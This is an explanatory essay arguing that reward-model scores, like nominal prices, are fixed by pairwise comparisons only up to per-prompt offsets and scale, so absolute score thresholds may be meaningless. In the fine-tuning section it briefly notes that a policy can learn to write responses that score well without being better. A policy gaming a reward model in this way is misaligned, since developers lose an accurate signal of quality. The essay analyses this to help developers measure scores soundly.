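# Reward-Model Scores and Nominal Prices: Whether Absolute Score Thresholds Mean Anything

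## Nominal prices, money illusion and reward models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which predicts how much people (or an AI system standing in for them) would like the response. Developers use reward models to train and filter language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. These comparisons contain information about how much better one response is than another, but not about the absolute level of the scores. If every response to a prompt scored 100 points higher, so that a 3 became a 103, the scores would fit the comparisons equally well.

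Money prices are similar. If every price and wage in a country doubled overnight, a loaf of bread would cost twice as many dollars, but earning the money to buy it would take the same amount of work. Economists distinguish a good's price in money from its price in other goods. They call it money illusion when someone judges by money amounts without allowing for a change in the general price level.

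The comparison matters in practice because engineers sometimes use absolute scores in rules, such as accepting any response that scores above 3. Such a threshold may not mean anything, and a person who trusts it may be making the same mistake as a worker who celebrates a 3 percent raise in a year of 5 percent inflation.

### Nominal and relative prices

A nominal price is a price in units of money, such as $5. A relative price is the ratio of two prices, which gives the cost of one good in terms of another. Suppose a loaf of bread costs $4, a haircut costs $20 and an hour's work pays $20. The table compares two ways the loaf's price could rise to $5.

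| | Before | Everything up 25% | Only bread up 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaf of bread | $4 | $5 | $5 |
| Haircut | $20 | $25 | $20 |
| Hour's wage | $20 | $25 | $20 |
| Loaves per haircut | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Loaves per hour of work | 5 | 5 | 4 |

When all nominal prices, including wages, rise by the same factor, relative prices don't change. An hour's work still buys five loaves or one haircut. This is true whatever the size of the factor. In an example from a Macmillan economics textbook, all American prices and wages are cut to a seventh of their level, and real wages (wages divided by the price level) stay the same.

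When only the price of bread rises, bread becomes more expensive relative to haircuts and hourly wages, so people have a reason to eat less of it. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Rising Relative Prices or Inflation* (2008), a rising relative price indicates that demand is outstripping supply, so buyers look for substitutes and producers bring more of the good to market. A general rise in prices does not indicate this. A shopper who looks only at the bread shelf sees a $5 price tag in both cases and cannot tell which kind of rise has occurred.

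The general price level is the common factor by which all money prices can rise or fall together. Nobody observes it directly, so statisticians estimate it from the cost of a basket of goods. In Canada, Statistics Canada adds up the cost of a virtual basket of food, shelter, clothing, haircuts and other common purchases every month (Bank of Canada, 2025). The total represents the price level, and inflation is its percentage change over a year. In practice, changes in the general price level are mixed with changes in relative prices. The Cleveland Fed observed during the 2008 commodity boom that policymakers often cannot quickly separate a jump in commodity prices from underlying inflation, since oil enters the cost of so many other goods.

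When all prices and wages rise together, sums fixed in dollars still lose value. If bread goes from $4 to $5 a loaf, a $100 note buys 20 loaves instead of 25. A shopper whose rule is never to pay more than $4.50 for a loaf will buy bread before the rise and refuse it afterwards, even though it takes the same amount of work to earn a loaf. The same refusal would make some sense if only bread had gone up, because bread would then be more expensive relative to wages and other goods.

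### Money illusion

The Yale economist Irving Fisher gave the best-known definition of money illusion in the 1928 book *The Money Illusion*. People have this illusion when they don't notice that a currency itself "expands or shrinks in value". Fisher wrote that almost everyone thinks the value of their own country's currency is fixed and only foreign currencies change, much as people before Copernicus thought the earth was at rest.

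Fisher (1926), in *The Interest of Bankers and Business Men in Stable Money*, an address to a Pittsburgh audience, recalled buying a shirt in Germany while the mark was collapsing. The shopkeeper told him that replacing the shirt would cost her as much as he was paying, but that she was still making a profit because she had bought it for less. Her books showed a profit in marks, but the marks she received had less purchasing power than those she had paid for the shirt. Of 24 German business people Fisher questioned on that trip, only one, an accountant, had any idea that the mark had changed.

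Fisher's remedy was to convert money amounts with an index number, an average of price changes across many goods. If sugar rises 4 percent and wheat 10 percent, and the two count equally, the index rises from 100 to 107. The conversion can show that what looks like a gain is a loss. Fisher imagined a company that paid $4 million in dividends in 1913 and $5 million in 1926, an apparent rise of 25 percent. A 1926 dollar bought what 65 cents had bought in 1913, so the later dividend was worth $3.25 million in 1913 dollars, about 19 percent less than the earlier one.

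Seventy years later, Shafir, Diamond and Tversky (1997) looked for the effect in *Money Illusion* by surveying people at Newark airport and in two New Jersey shopping malls, as well as undergraduates at Princeton. *Money Illusion in Large Language Models* (Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione, 2025) reprints the survey questions with the original percentages.

The first question was about Ann and Barbara, who both start work on $30,000. Ann gets a 2 percent raise after a year without inflation, and Barbara gets 5 percent after a year with 4 percent inflation. In first-year dollars, Ann now earns $30,600 and Barbara about $30,290. In one group, 71 percent said Ann was doing better "in economic terms". A second group heard the same story, and 64 percent said Barbara was happier. In a third group, 65 percent thought Ann was more likely to leave for another job.

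Respondents made a larger error on the house-sale question. Adam, Ben and Carl each buy a house for $200,000 and sell it a year later. Adam sells for $154,000 after all prices have fallen by a quarter, Ben for $198,000 with prices unchanged, and Carl for $246,000 after prices have risen by a quarter. Goods that cost $200,000 at the start now cost $150,000 in Adam's economy and $250,000 in Carl's, so Adam has gained slightly and Carl has lost slightly. Yet 48 percent of respondents ranked Carl's deal first, against 37 percent for Adam's, and 53 percent ranked Adam's last.

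Another question was almost identical to the 25 percent example. Respondents imagined that all pay and prices had risen by a quarter in six months, and that an armchair they had meant to buy had gone from $400 to $500. Fifty-five percent said the change would make no difference to them, while 38 percent said they would be less likely to buy. When the item was an antique desk they had meant to sell, with the same price increase, 43 percent said they would now be more likely to sell. This question is a cleaner test of money illusion than the one about Ann and Barbara, because the armchair's real price hasn't changed, while someone who predicts that Barbara will be happier may be right.

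The survey also asked respondents to imagine being a manager selling computers for delivery in two years, when prices would probably be about 20 percent higher. They could agree now on $1,200 apiece or sell at the going price on delivery. When the wording explained that the going price would keep real profit about the same, 81 percent chose it. When the wording presented the $1,200 as the sure thing, 59 percent chose the going price. Shafir and colleagues concluded that people commonly think of a transaction in both nominal and real terms, with a bias towards the nominal.

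Later studies mostly support these findings, though the effects vary in strength. FORRT's *Money Illusion*, an entry in a register of replication studies, lists a 2021 repetition by Ziano and colleagues as successful. The effect on the income question was about as large as in the original, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.28 against 0.26. Mees and Franses (2011), in *Are Chinese Individuals prone to Money Illusion?*, put translated questions to more than 400 students and technology workers in Beijing. There, 82 percent thought the woman in Ann's position was better off economically and 61 percent thought the other woman was happier, close to the American figures. The house-sale illusion was much weaker. Only 12 percent ranked the seller with the largest nominal gain first, and 64 percent correctly chose the seller with the real gain. The armchair and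 desk questions did not reproduce the American pattern, since most respondents became less willing both to buy and to sell. Mees and Franses suggest that people in Beijing may associate inflation with hard times and put off any transaction.

It is less clear how much money illusion affects choices with something at stake. For *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, Petersen and Winn (2014) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants chose prices and earned payoffs. They found no evidence that anyone preferred a high nominal payoff to a high real one, though participants did use nominal payoffs as a shortcut for choosing among options with equal real payoffs. Participants' prices adjusted slowly mostly because the task was difficult, and money illusion had only a secondary effect. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how people describe and judge transactions than of how they act when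 the real payoff is in front of them.

### Reward models and their uses

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers start with a language model and add a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. They then collect comparisons in which a judge sees a prompt with two responses and marks one as preferred. The judge does not have to rate either response, so a choice between two excellent answers looks the same in the data as a choice between two bad ones.

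For each comparison, the reward model scores both responses, and a formula called the Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between the scores into a probability that the judge prefers the first response. If the preferred response has the lower score, training adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise that response's score relative to the other. If the preferred response is already far ahead, the adjustment is tiny. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score responses that no judge has seen. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gap between scores.

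Developers use reward-model scores in several ways. One is to train a policy, the language model that writes the responses. The reward model scores the policy's responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Another use is best-of-N, in which the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy. Developers may also set a fixed threshold, and the system accepts a response, keeps it as training data or treats it as safe if it scores above that threshold.

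Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt, and a reward model scores them 1.2, 3.4, 0.7 and 2.9. Best-of-four keeps the response that scored 3.4, and a threshold of 3 accepts only that one. Another reward model might fit the judges' choices equally well but score every response to this prompt one point higher, at 2.2, 4.4, 1.7 and 3.9. Best-of-four would keep the same response, but the threshold would now accept two. If every score were one point lower than in the first case, the threshold would accept none, even though the responses and the gaps between their scores would be the same.

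The threshold of 3 behaves here like the shopper's limit of $4.50. A general rise in prices multiplies every price by a common factor, while a shift in scores adds a common amount to each score. Both leave the comparisons between items intact but can change the result of any rule that uses a fixed number.

### Two meanings of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. People who ask what happens to reward-model scores "during fine-tuning" may mean either of two processes, and the comparison with prices is different for each.

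When a developer retrains a reward model on new comparisons, the score of an unchanged response can fall, for example from 3.4 to 1.9. Part of the drop may be specific to that response, because the new comparisons went against answers of its kind, and part may be a shift common to all responses to the prompt. The first part resembles a change in a relative price and the second a change in the general price level. The drop in this one score does not show how large each part is. A threshold of 3 chosen for the old version is not guaranteed to mean the same thing for the new one.

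Alternatively, the developer may freeze the reward model's parameters and train the policy against it. A given response to a given prompt then keeps the same score throughout training. The average score usually rises, but only because the policy has begun to write different responses. Similarly, a household's bill rises without inflation if it starts buying more expensive goods from an unchanged price list. A threshold of 3 continues to admit the same responses, but they may not deserve to pass, because a policy can learn to write responses that score well without being any better.

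In many projects, developers train a policy for a while, collect comparisons between its newest responses, retrain the reward model on them, and then resume training the policy with the new version. If the average score rises from 2 to 3 over several such rounds, the rise could come from changes in the policy's responses, from a reward model that now scores everything a point higher, or from some of each.

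## What pairwise comparisons determine

Adding the same constant to all of a reward model's scores does not change how well they fit the judges' choices, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores.

### The Bradley-Terry formula and loss

The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952, and analysts have long used it to rate chess players and sports teams. Each competitor has a strength, a positive number p, and the chance that competitor 1 beats competitor 2 is competitor 1's share of their combined strength:

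P(1 beats 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

A team of strength 3 therefore beats a team of strength 1 three times in four. In reward modelling, the competitors are two responses to the same prompt, and a response wins if the judge prefers it. Scores can be negative but strengths cannot, so developers set p = exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r₁), as Lambert does in deriving the loss, gives

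P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Training needs a measure of how badly the scores fit the judges' choices, called the loss. For a prompt x, a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, it is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores below it. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss over all comparisons, which is equivalent to maximizing the probability the model assigns to the judges' choices.

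| Gap (chosen minus rejected) | Odds of the judge's choice | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 to 1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

### Shifting all the scores for a prompt

Let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone. It might be 100 for every prompt, or 5 for questions about cooking and −3 for questions in French. Add it to every score to get a new reward model, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). The gap between two responses to the same prompt is then

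r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The two c(x) terms cancel. The probability and the loss depend only on the gap, so both are unchanged for every comparison in the data.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and describe the ambiguity as well known in this family of models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that adding such a function also preserves the ranking of responses within each prompt and the share of comparisons the reward model gets right. A developer therefore cannot detect the shift by testing the reward model on new same-prompt comparisons.

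If the data fixed the preference probability for every pair of responses to a prompt, the scores for that prompt could vary only by this shift. The logistic function gives a different probability for each score gap, so two reward models with the same probabilities must have the same gaps. If the second model scores one response 4 points higher than the first does, it must score every other response to that prompt 4 points higher too.

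*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons determine scores up to a single additive constant only if they link all the items together. Suppose a prompt has four responses, and judges compare the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Adding the same constant to both scores in one pair is consistent with the same comparisons, so they don't determine whether the first response is better than the third. Sparse links are normal in reward modelling. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) report that a typical dataset with N responses has only N/2 comparisons, so each response appears once.

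Developers can still get useful scores from such data because they train one function for all prompts and responses, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes, instead of estimating a separate number for each response. The function generalises from one text to similar ones. It also gives every prompt a definite offset, so scores for different prompts look comparable.

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, so adding the same offset to both leaves it unchanged. A trained model's offset depends on its starting parameters and on side effects of learning the score differences. The offset may still carry some information about quality, but the pairwise loss does not ensure this.

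### Scores as logarithms of prices

Multiplying both strengths in the formula p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) by the same factor doesn't change the result, which depends only on their ratio. Similarly, the number of loaves a haircut is worth depends only on the ratio of their prices. Strengths therefore behave like prices, and scores, which are the logarithms of strengths, behave like logarithms of prices.

The natural logarithms of the prices of the $4 loaf and the $20 haircut are 1.39 and 3.00, a gap of 1.61. A general price rise of 25 percent adds 0.22 to both, making them 1.61 and 3.22, so the gap stays the same. A reward model that scored two responses 1.39 and 3.00 would predict that judges prefer the second five times in six, and it would make the same prediction if the scores were 1.61 and 3.22.

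| Prices | Reward-model scores |
|---|---|
| Price of a good | exp(score) |
| Logarithm of the price | Score |
| Ratio of two prices | Odds that a judge prefers one response to the other |
| All prices double | All scores rise by 0.69 |
| A price of one dollar | A score of zero |

The last row shows why a score of zero has no built-in meaning. The natural logarithm of a one-dollar price is zero only because the price is quoted in dollars. If shops quoted prices in cents, it would be 4.6.

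The likeness is only arithmetic, since nobody pays exp(score) for a response. It also holds only for a single prompt. A country has one general price level, but a reward model trained on same-prompt comparisons has a separate undetermined score level for every prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls the zero level "arbitrary for each prompt". A dataset with 10,000 prompts therefore leaves at least 10,000 constants undetermined, whereas a country's relative prices leave one.

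Judges in same-prompt comparisons never weigh a response to one prompt against a response to another, so each prompt's scores are like prices in a separate currency with no exchange rate. If a meal costs 30 in one country and 900 in another, those numbers alone don't show which meal is more expensive. With real currencies, a traveller could look up the exchange rate or compare the price of the same loaf in both places, but same-prompt comparisons provide no equivalent of either.

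### One threshold for two prompts

Suppose prompt A has two responses with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and prompt B has two with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. A developer accepts any response that scores above 0.8. Now suppose both of A's scores fall by 1.5 and both of B's rise by 1.0.

| Response | Original score | Accepted? | Shifted score | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 2.0 | Yes | 0.5 | No |
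| A, worse | 1.0 | Yes | −0.5 | No |
| B, better | 0.5 | No | 1.5 | Yes |
| B, worse | −0.5 | No | 0.5 | No |

The score gap between the two answers is 1.0 for both prompts, before and after the shift. Both versions of the reward model therefore predict that judges will prefer the better answer with a probability of 0.73, and both have a loss of 0.31 on each comparison where judges do prefer it. Yet the developer accepts both answers to A and neither answer to B under the original scores, but only one answer to B under the shifted scores. The comparisons give no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

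After the shifts in the table, no single threshold accepts both answers to A and rejects both answers to B, because a threshold low enough to accept the worse answer to A, at −0.5, would accept all four. If all four scores had instead risen by 1.0, a threshold of 1.8 would have restored the original result, much as a shopper can raise a price limit in line with inflation. With the shifts in the table, the developer would need a separate correction for each prompt, and same-prompt comparisons contain no information about its size.

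The same problem affects a rule with no fixed threshold, such as keeping the highest-scoring response in the whole pool. That rule selects an answer to A before the shift and an answer to B afterwards. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski make the general point that shifting scores without changing any within-prompt comparison can change any selection that pools responses from several prompts.

### The unit of a score gap

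In principle, comparisons also determine the scale of the scores. Doubling every score would turn a gap of 1 between two responses into a gap of 2, and raise the predicted probability that judges choose the higher-scoring response from 0.73 to 0.88. If judges choose that response 73 percent of the time, the average loss is 0.58 with a gap of 1, 0.66 with a gap of 2 and 0.61 with a gap of 0.5. Training minimises this loss, so it moves the gap toward 1. General inflation has no equivalent of this change of scale, because it leaves price ratios unchanged. Doubling the logarithm of every price would square every price ratio, so a haircut that used to cost five loaves would cost 25.

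The logistic function puts score gaps in units of log-odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response by about 2.7. Sun and colleagues spell out an assumption about annotators that would justify this function. Under this assumption, each annotator sees a response's true value plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response looks better. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the difference instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of preferring a response that scores one point higher would be 0.84 rather than 0.73.

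The unit thus depends on how much annotators' judgements vary. If a second group of annotators had biases spread twice as widely, a reward model fitted to their choices would halve the score gap between the same two responses, even though the responses were no closer in quality. When the amount of noise in the judgements is unknown, comparisons don't determine the scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves this for a model that learns a separate amount of noise for each response, since multiplying all the scores and all the noise by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) shows something similar for experts who differ in reliability. The data determine only the product of an expert's reliability and the score gap, so a gap of 2 with a reliability of 1 predicts the same choices as a gap of 1 with a reliability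 of 2.

A small gap can also mean that judges missed something. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. Suppose one of two fluent medical answers contains a dangerous error that most judges overlook. The judges split evenly, so the fitted gap is near zero. The gap predicts their choices well but understates how much better the answer without the error is.

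### One-sided comparisons

Comparisons also don't determine the scale when judges always agree. If every judge prefers response 1 to response 2, the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10.

This can happen across a whole dataset even if judges disagree, because developers often collect just one judgement per pair. A large network may be able to score the chosen response higher in every training comparison. Statisticians call such data perfectly separable. Each doubling of all the scores then lowers the loss further. According to Lambert, developers usually make only one pass through the data when training a reward model, to avoid overfitting. This also limits how far the gaps can grow, but their size then depends partly on when training stops. A gap of 4 in one reward model and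 a gap of 8 in another may come from the same judges and comparisons.

Large gaps are hard to estimate even when judges do not all agree. Preference probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 6.9, a difference of 2.3 points, but it takes thousands of judgements to tell the two probabilities apart reliably. Near an even split, the same 0.009 difference in probability changes the gap by only 0.04. When two responses are far apart in score, their order may be reliable even if the exact size of the gap is not. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in value.

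### How the sampled responses affect the gaps

The examples so far have assumed that some set of scores fits the judges' preferences, but such a set may not exist. According to Xing, when the comparisons are connected, one exists if and only if the log-odds of each response being preferred to the next sum to zero around every loop of responses.

Prices from a single list always meet this condition. If an hour's work buys one haircut and a haircut costs five loaves, then five loaves buy an hour's work, so trading work for a haircut, the haircut for loaves and the loaves for work produces no gain or loss. Judges' preferences need not meet it. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people who each rank three responses consistently. Two of the three prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and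 two prefer the third to the first. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are equal, and the reward model predicts an even split on every pair, although the judges divide two to one.

When no scores fit the preferences exactly, training finds a compromise that depends on which responses appear in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that the best fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses sampled for comparison. It follows (their Theorem 2) that if the Bradley-Terry model cannot match the preferences exactly, some other way of sampling the same responses yields different score gaps, even when the judges' preferences stay the same.

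An example adapted from Xing shows how large the effect can be. Judges prefer response A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent, and B to C 88 percent. If each pair is equally common and C's score is set to zero, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. B ranks first even though judges usually prefer A to either alternative, because B beats C so often that its average win rate is 64 percent, compared with 60 percent for A.

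Now suppose the policy produces A and B 45 percent of the time each, and C 10 percent of the time. If developers draw pairs from its output, they compare A with B four and a half times as often as they compare either one with C. The best-fitting scores become about 1.17 for A and 0.92 for B, which reverses their order even though the judges' preferences haven't changed.

| | A | B | C | A minus B |
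|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each response equally common | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0 | −0.13 |
| C rare | 1.17 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the same constant to every score would not undo this change, because the gap between scores has changed. The closest economic comparison is a change in measured relative prices caused only by surveying different shops.

Some evidence suggests that real preferences depart slightly from the Bradley-Terry model. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairings of 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Inconsistency around loops accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was true and only chance produced loops. Chance alone would produce a result that high less than 1 percent of the time. The data compare whole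 language models and combine votes from many people on many prompts. Combining votes this way can itself create loops, so the result does not measure how badly the formula fits responses to a single prompt.

The formula uses only differences between scores, but any particular difference may be inaccurate. The score gap between two responses to the same prompt is most trustworthy when judges have compared similar responses many times, disagreed to some extent, and expressed preferences roughly consistent with a single ranking.

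### Comparisons across prompts

Each prompt's scores can be shifted by a separate constant c(x) without changing the predicted preferences because developers compare responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula also allows comparisons across prompts. If a judge compares response y₁ to prompt A with response y₂ to prompt B, the probability of preferring y₁ is σ(r(A, y₁) − r(B, y₂)). Adding c(x) to the scores then changes the gap by c(A) − c(B), which is zero only if both prompts receive the same shift.

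In the two-prompt example, the worse answer to A originally scores 1.0 and the better answer to B scores 0.5, so the reward model predicts a 0.62 probability that judges will prefer the answer to A. After the shift, the scores are −0.5 and 1.5, and the probability falls to 0.12. A few dozen judgements of this pair would be enough to choose between the two versions.

If enough cross-prompt comparisons link all the prompts, c(x) must be the same for every prompt, and only one constant remains free. Linking 10,000 prompts takes at least 9,999 such comparisons, and many more to estimate the offsets accurately. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, warn that estimates can be unstable when comparisons are sparse or poorly connected. They apply the model to school assessment, where teachers compare pairs of essays.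 When all the essays are connected, requiring the scores to sum to zero fixes the remaining constant, but it doesn't show whether the average essay is any good. A reward model with linked prompts would likewise need other data to give its zero a meaning.

In an online explanation of their work, Sun, Shen and Ton compare same-prompt data to football leagues whose players compete only within their own city. Each city can rank its players, but nobody knows how the best player in one city would do in another until the cities play each other. Cross-city matches are like exchange rates, which give the world one price level again once they link every currency.

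The football analogy makes the annotator's job look easier than it is. Two players can meet on the same pitch under the same rules, but answers to different questions serve different purposes. An annotator might have to compare a perfect answer to "What is the capital of Peru?" with a useful but incomplete plan for treating a rare disease. The first does everything its prompt asked for, while the second may be worth far more to the person who asked. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts are easier than others and more likely to get helpful answers. The instructions would have to specify whether annotators should judge success relative to the prompt's difficulty or judge usefulness alone. That choice would change what the score levels mean and how a threshold applies to the two answers.

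Sun and colleagues also argue that cross-prompt comparisons can make annotation more accurate. Two random answers to one prompt are often similar, so judges make many mistakes. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in value, which makes the better one easier to identify. They tested this with six language models and two prompt datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. With 40,000 comparisons in each condition, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs outperformed those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the same-prompt responses were close in quality and shrank when they were diverse.

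These experiments used existing reward models in place of human annotators, so they provide little evidence about whether people can make such comparisons. Any two reward-model scores can be compared, even if the comparison has no clear meaning. If a reward model was trained on same-prompt data, its prompt offsets were arbitrary, and its cross-prompt choices would pass those offsets on to a model trained on them. The experiments also measured success by best-of-500, which depends only on the order of scores within a prompt. The improvement is therefore evidence of better rankings within prompts, but not of more accurate offsets between them.

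## Why scores change during fine-tuning

The average score of a policy's responses can rise from 2.5 to 3.3 even though the responses have become slightly worse. To see how much of a rise is nominal, a developer can keep a fixed set of reference responses for each prompt and score them again with every new version of the reward model. Their mean score is a measure of the prompt offset, and the score of any response is the offset plus a gap:

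r(x, y) = b(x) + g(x, y)

Here b(x) is the mean score of the reference responses to prompt x, and g(x, y) is how far response y scores above or below that mean. If a new reward model scores every response to a prompt 2 points higher, b(x) rises by 2 and every g(x, y) stays the same.

### Offsets, prompt mix and gaps

Let w(x) be the share of the policy's responses that answer prompt x, and let G(x) be their average gap. The policy's average score is then the sum of w(x) × [b(x) + G(x)] over all prompts. With a prime marking the values after a change, the average moves by

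Σ w′(b′ − b) + Σ (w′ − w)(b + G) + Σ w′(G′ − G)

These terms measure the change in offsets, the change in the mix of prompts and the change in gaps.

Suppose half the prompts are about cooking and half about coding, and all prompts on a subject have the same offset. The developer retrains the reward model, trains the policy further and increases the share of coding prompts.

| | Share of prompts | Offset | Average gap | Average score |
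|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, before | 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Cooking, after | 25% | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Coding, before | 50% | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Coding, after | 75% | 3.2 | 0.3 | 3.5 |

The overall average rises from 2.5 to 3.3. Higher offsets contribute 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the move towards coding contributes 0.25 × (3.5 − 1.5) = 0.5. Gaps contribute 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.75 × 0.2 = −0.1, which means the policy has become slightly worse on average relative to the reference responses.

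The change in offsets corresponds to inflation. The contribution of the prompt mix is equally uninformative here. The policy originally scored 0.5 above the reference responses on both subjects, so this contribution comes entirely from the higher offset for coding. Similarly, a retailer's average price across two countries would rise if it opened more shops in the country with the smaller currency unit.

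If the original reward model had scored every cooking response 2 points higher, it would have fitted the comparisons equally well. The average would have started at 3.5 and fallen by 0.2, instead of rising by 0.8. The contribution of the gaps would still have been −0.1. When the policy is better at one subject than another, the Σ (w′ − w)G part of the prompt-mix term is also real.

The exact amounts depend on the weights, a familiar problem in price statistics. If the developer weighted the changes in offsets and gaps by the old shares of prompts, offsets would contribute 0.6, the mix 0.2 and gaps nothing.

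Gaps between scores can change because the new reward model scores the same responses differently, because the policy writes different responses, or both. The developer can separate these effects by scoring the policy's old responses with the new reward model. Any change in the gaps between those responses comes from retraining the reward model, and the rest comes from the policy.

### Choosing the reference responses

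A price index depends on the goods in its basket. If bread rises from $4 to $5 and no other price changes, a basket of only bread shows 25 percent inflation, and a basket of haircuts shows none. Reference responses have the same weakness, because the score change they show depends on which responses are chosen.

Suppose a new reward model scores long responses 1 point lower than the old one did and scores short responses the same. If all the reference responses are long, the offset falls by 1, so every short response appears to gain a point relative to it. If they are all short, the offset stays the same and every long response appears to lose a point. In both cases, the gap between any long response and any short one changes by 1 point. The choice of reference responses affects only how much of the change in scores counts as nominal.

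Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much the choice of reference responses matters. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each, subtracted the mean score of twelve reference responses from each response's score, and kept the top 30 percent of all the responses. The reference responses came from two small language models, Qwen and Llama. When they used only six responses from Qwen as references, the average human rating of the selected responses fell by 0.03 to 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 4, depending on the reward model. When they used only six from Llama, it changed by between −0.04 and +0.04. The differences are modest, but they come from swapping one ordinary set of references for another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski concede that none of their sets isolates the part of the score that depends only on the prompt.

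A fixed set of references also becomes outdated. References from an early policy may be so much worse than current responses that few judges would ever compare the two, which would leave the gap between them poorly measured.

### What sets the level in a trained reward model

The output layer of a typical reward model computes a score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal representation. Developers usually start the weights at random values. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did so at the start of each of four rounds of retraining, so nothing in the procedure carried the overall level of the scores from one round to the next.

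Some reward models add a constant to every score. The constant cancels out when one score is subtracted from another, so the pairwise loss never changes it. If it starts at 0.3, it stays at 0.3 unless something else in the training changes it.

Fine-tuning changes the reward model's weights, which shifts the overall level of its scores as a side effect. Suppose the model represents a response by one number, which measures how detailed it is, and the score is w times that number. When w is 0, every response scores 0. In one comparison, the chosen response has a detail of 3 and the rejected response a detail of 1. If a training step raises w to 0.2, they score 0.6 and 0.2. The gap between them grows from 0 to 0.4, and their average also rises from 0 to 0.4.

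The same step also changes the scores of responses to other prompts. Two responses to a different prompt, with detail values of 5 and 6, now score 1.0 and 1.2, although no judge has compared them. If the judge had chosen the less detailed response in the original comparison, w would have fallen to −0.2 and all four scores would have become negative. A real network has thousands of parameters like w, and its representations also change during training, but shared parameters connect the score levels of different prompts in the same way.

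The size of these side effects varies between comparisons. *When Distance Distracts* shows that the size of a training update depends on both how wrong the predicted preference was and how different the representations of the two responses are. A pair of very different responses can therefore change the parameters, and so the score levels on unrelated prompts, more than a pair of similar responses that the reward model ranks just as badly.

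Regularisation, which discourages extreme solutions during training, also affects the level of a reward model's scores. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, which tends to keep scores near zero. The level has definite causes, but they include the random starting weights and the particular pairs in the data.

### Separately trained reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran into the undetermined level in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined several reward models into an ensemble. An ensemble can use the mean, median or minimum of its members' scores, which is meant to keep one member's mistake from deciding the outcome. Suppose three reward models have offsets of 10, 0 and −10 for a prompt, and each model's scores for different responses to it vary by only a few points. The minimum then always comes from the third model and the median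 always from the second, so the other two models don't affect the result. The mean still works because the offsets shift every response's mean score by the same amount.

Eisenstein and colleagues noted that such differences in offset could occur, and prevented them with a small penalty that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Their experiments are therefore mainly evidence about gaps between scores. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, which determine things like the starting parameters. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time.

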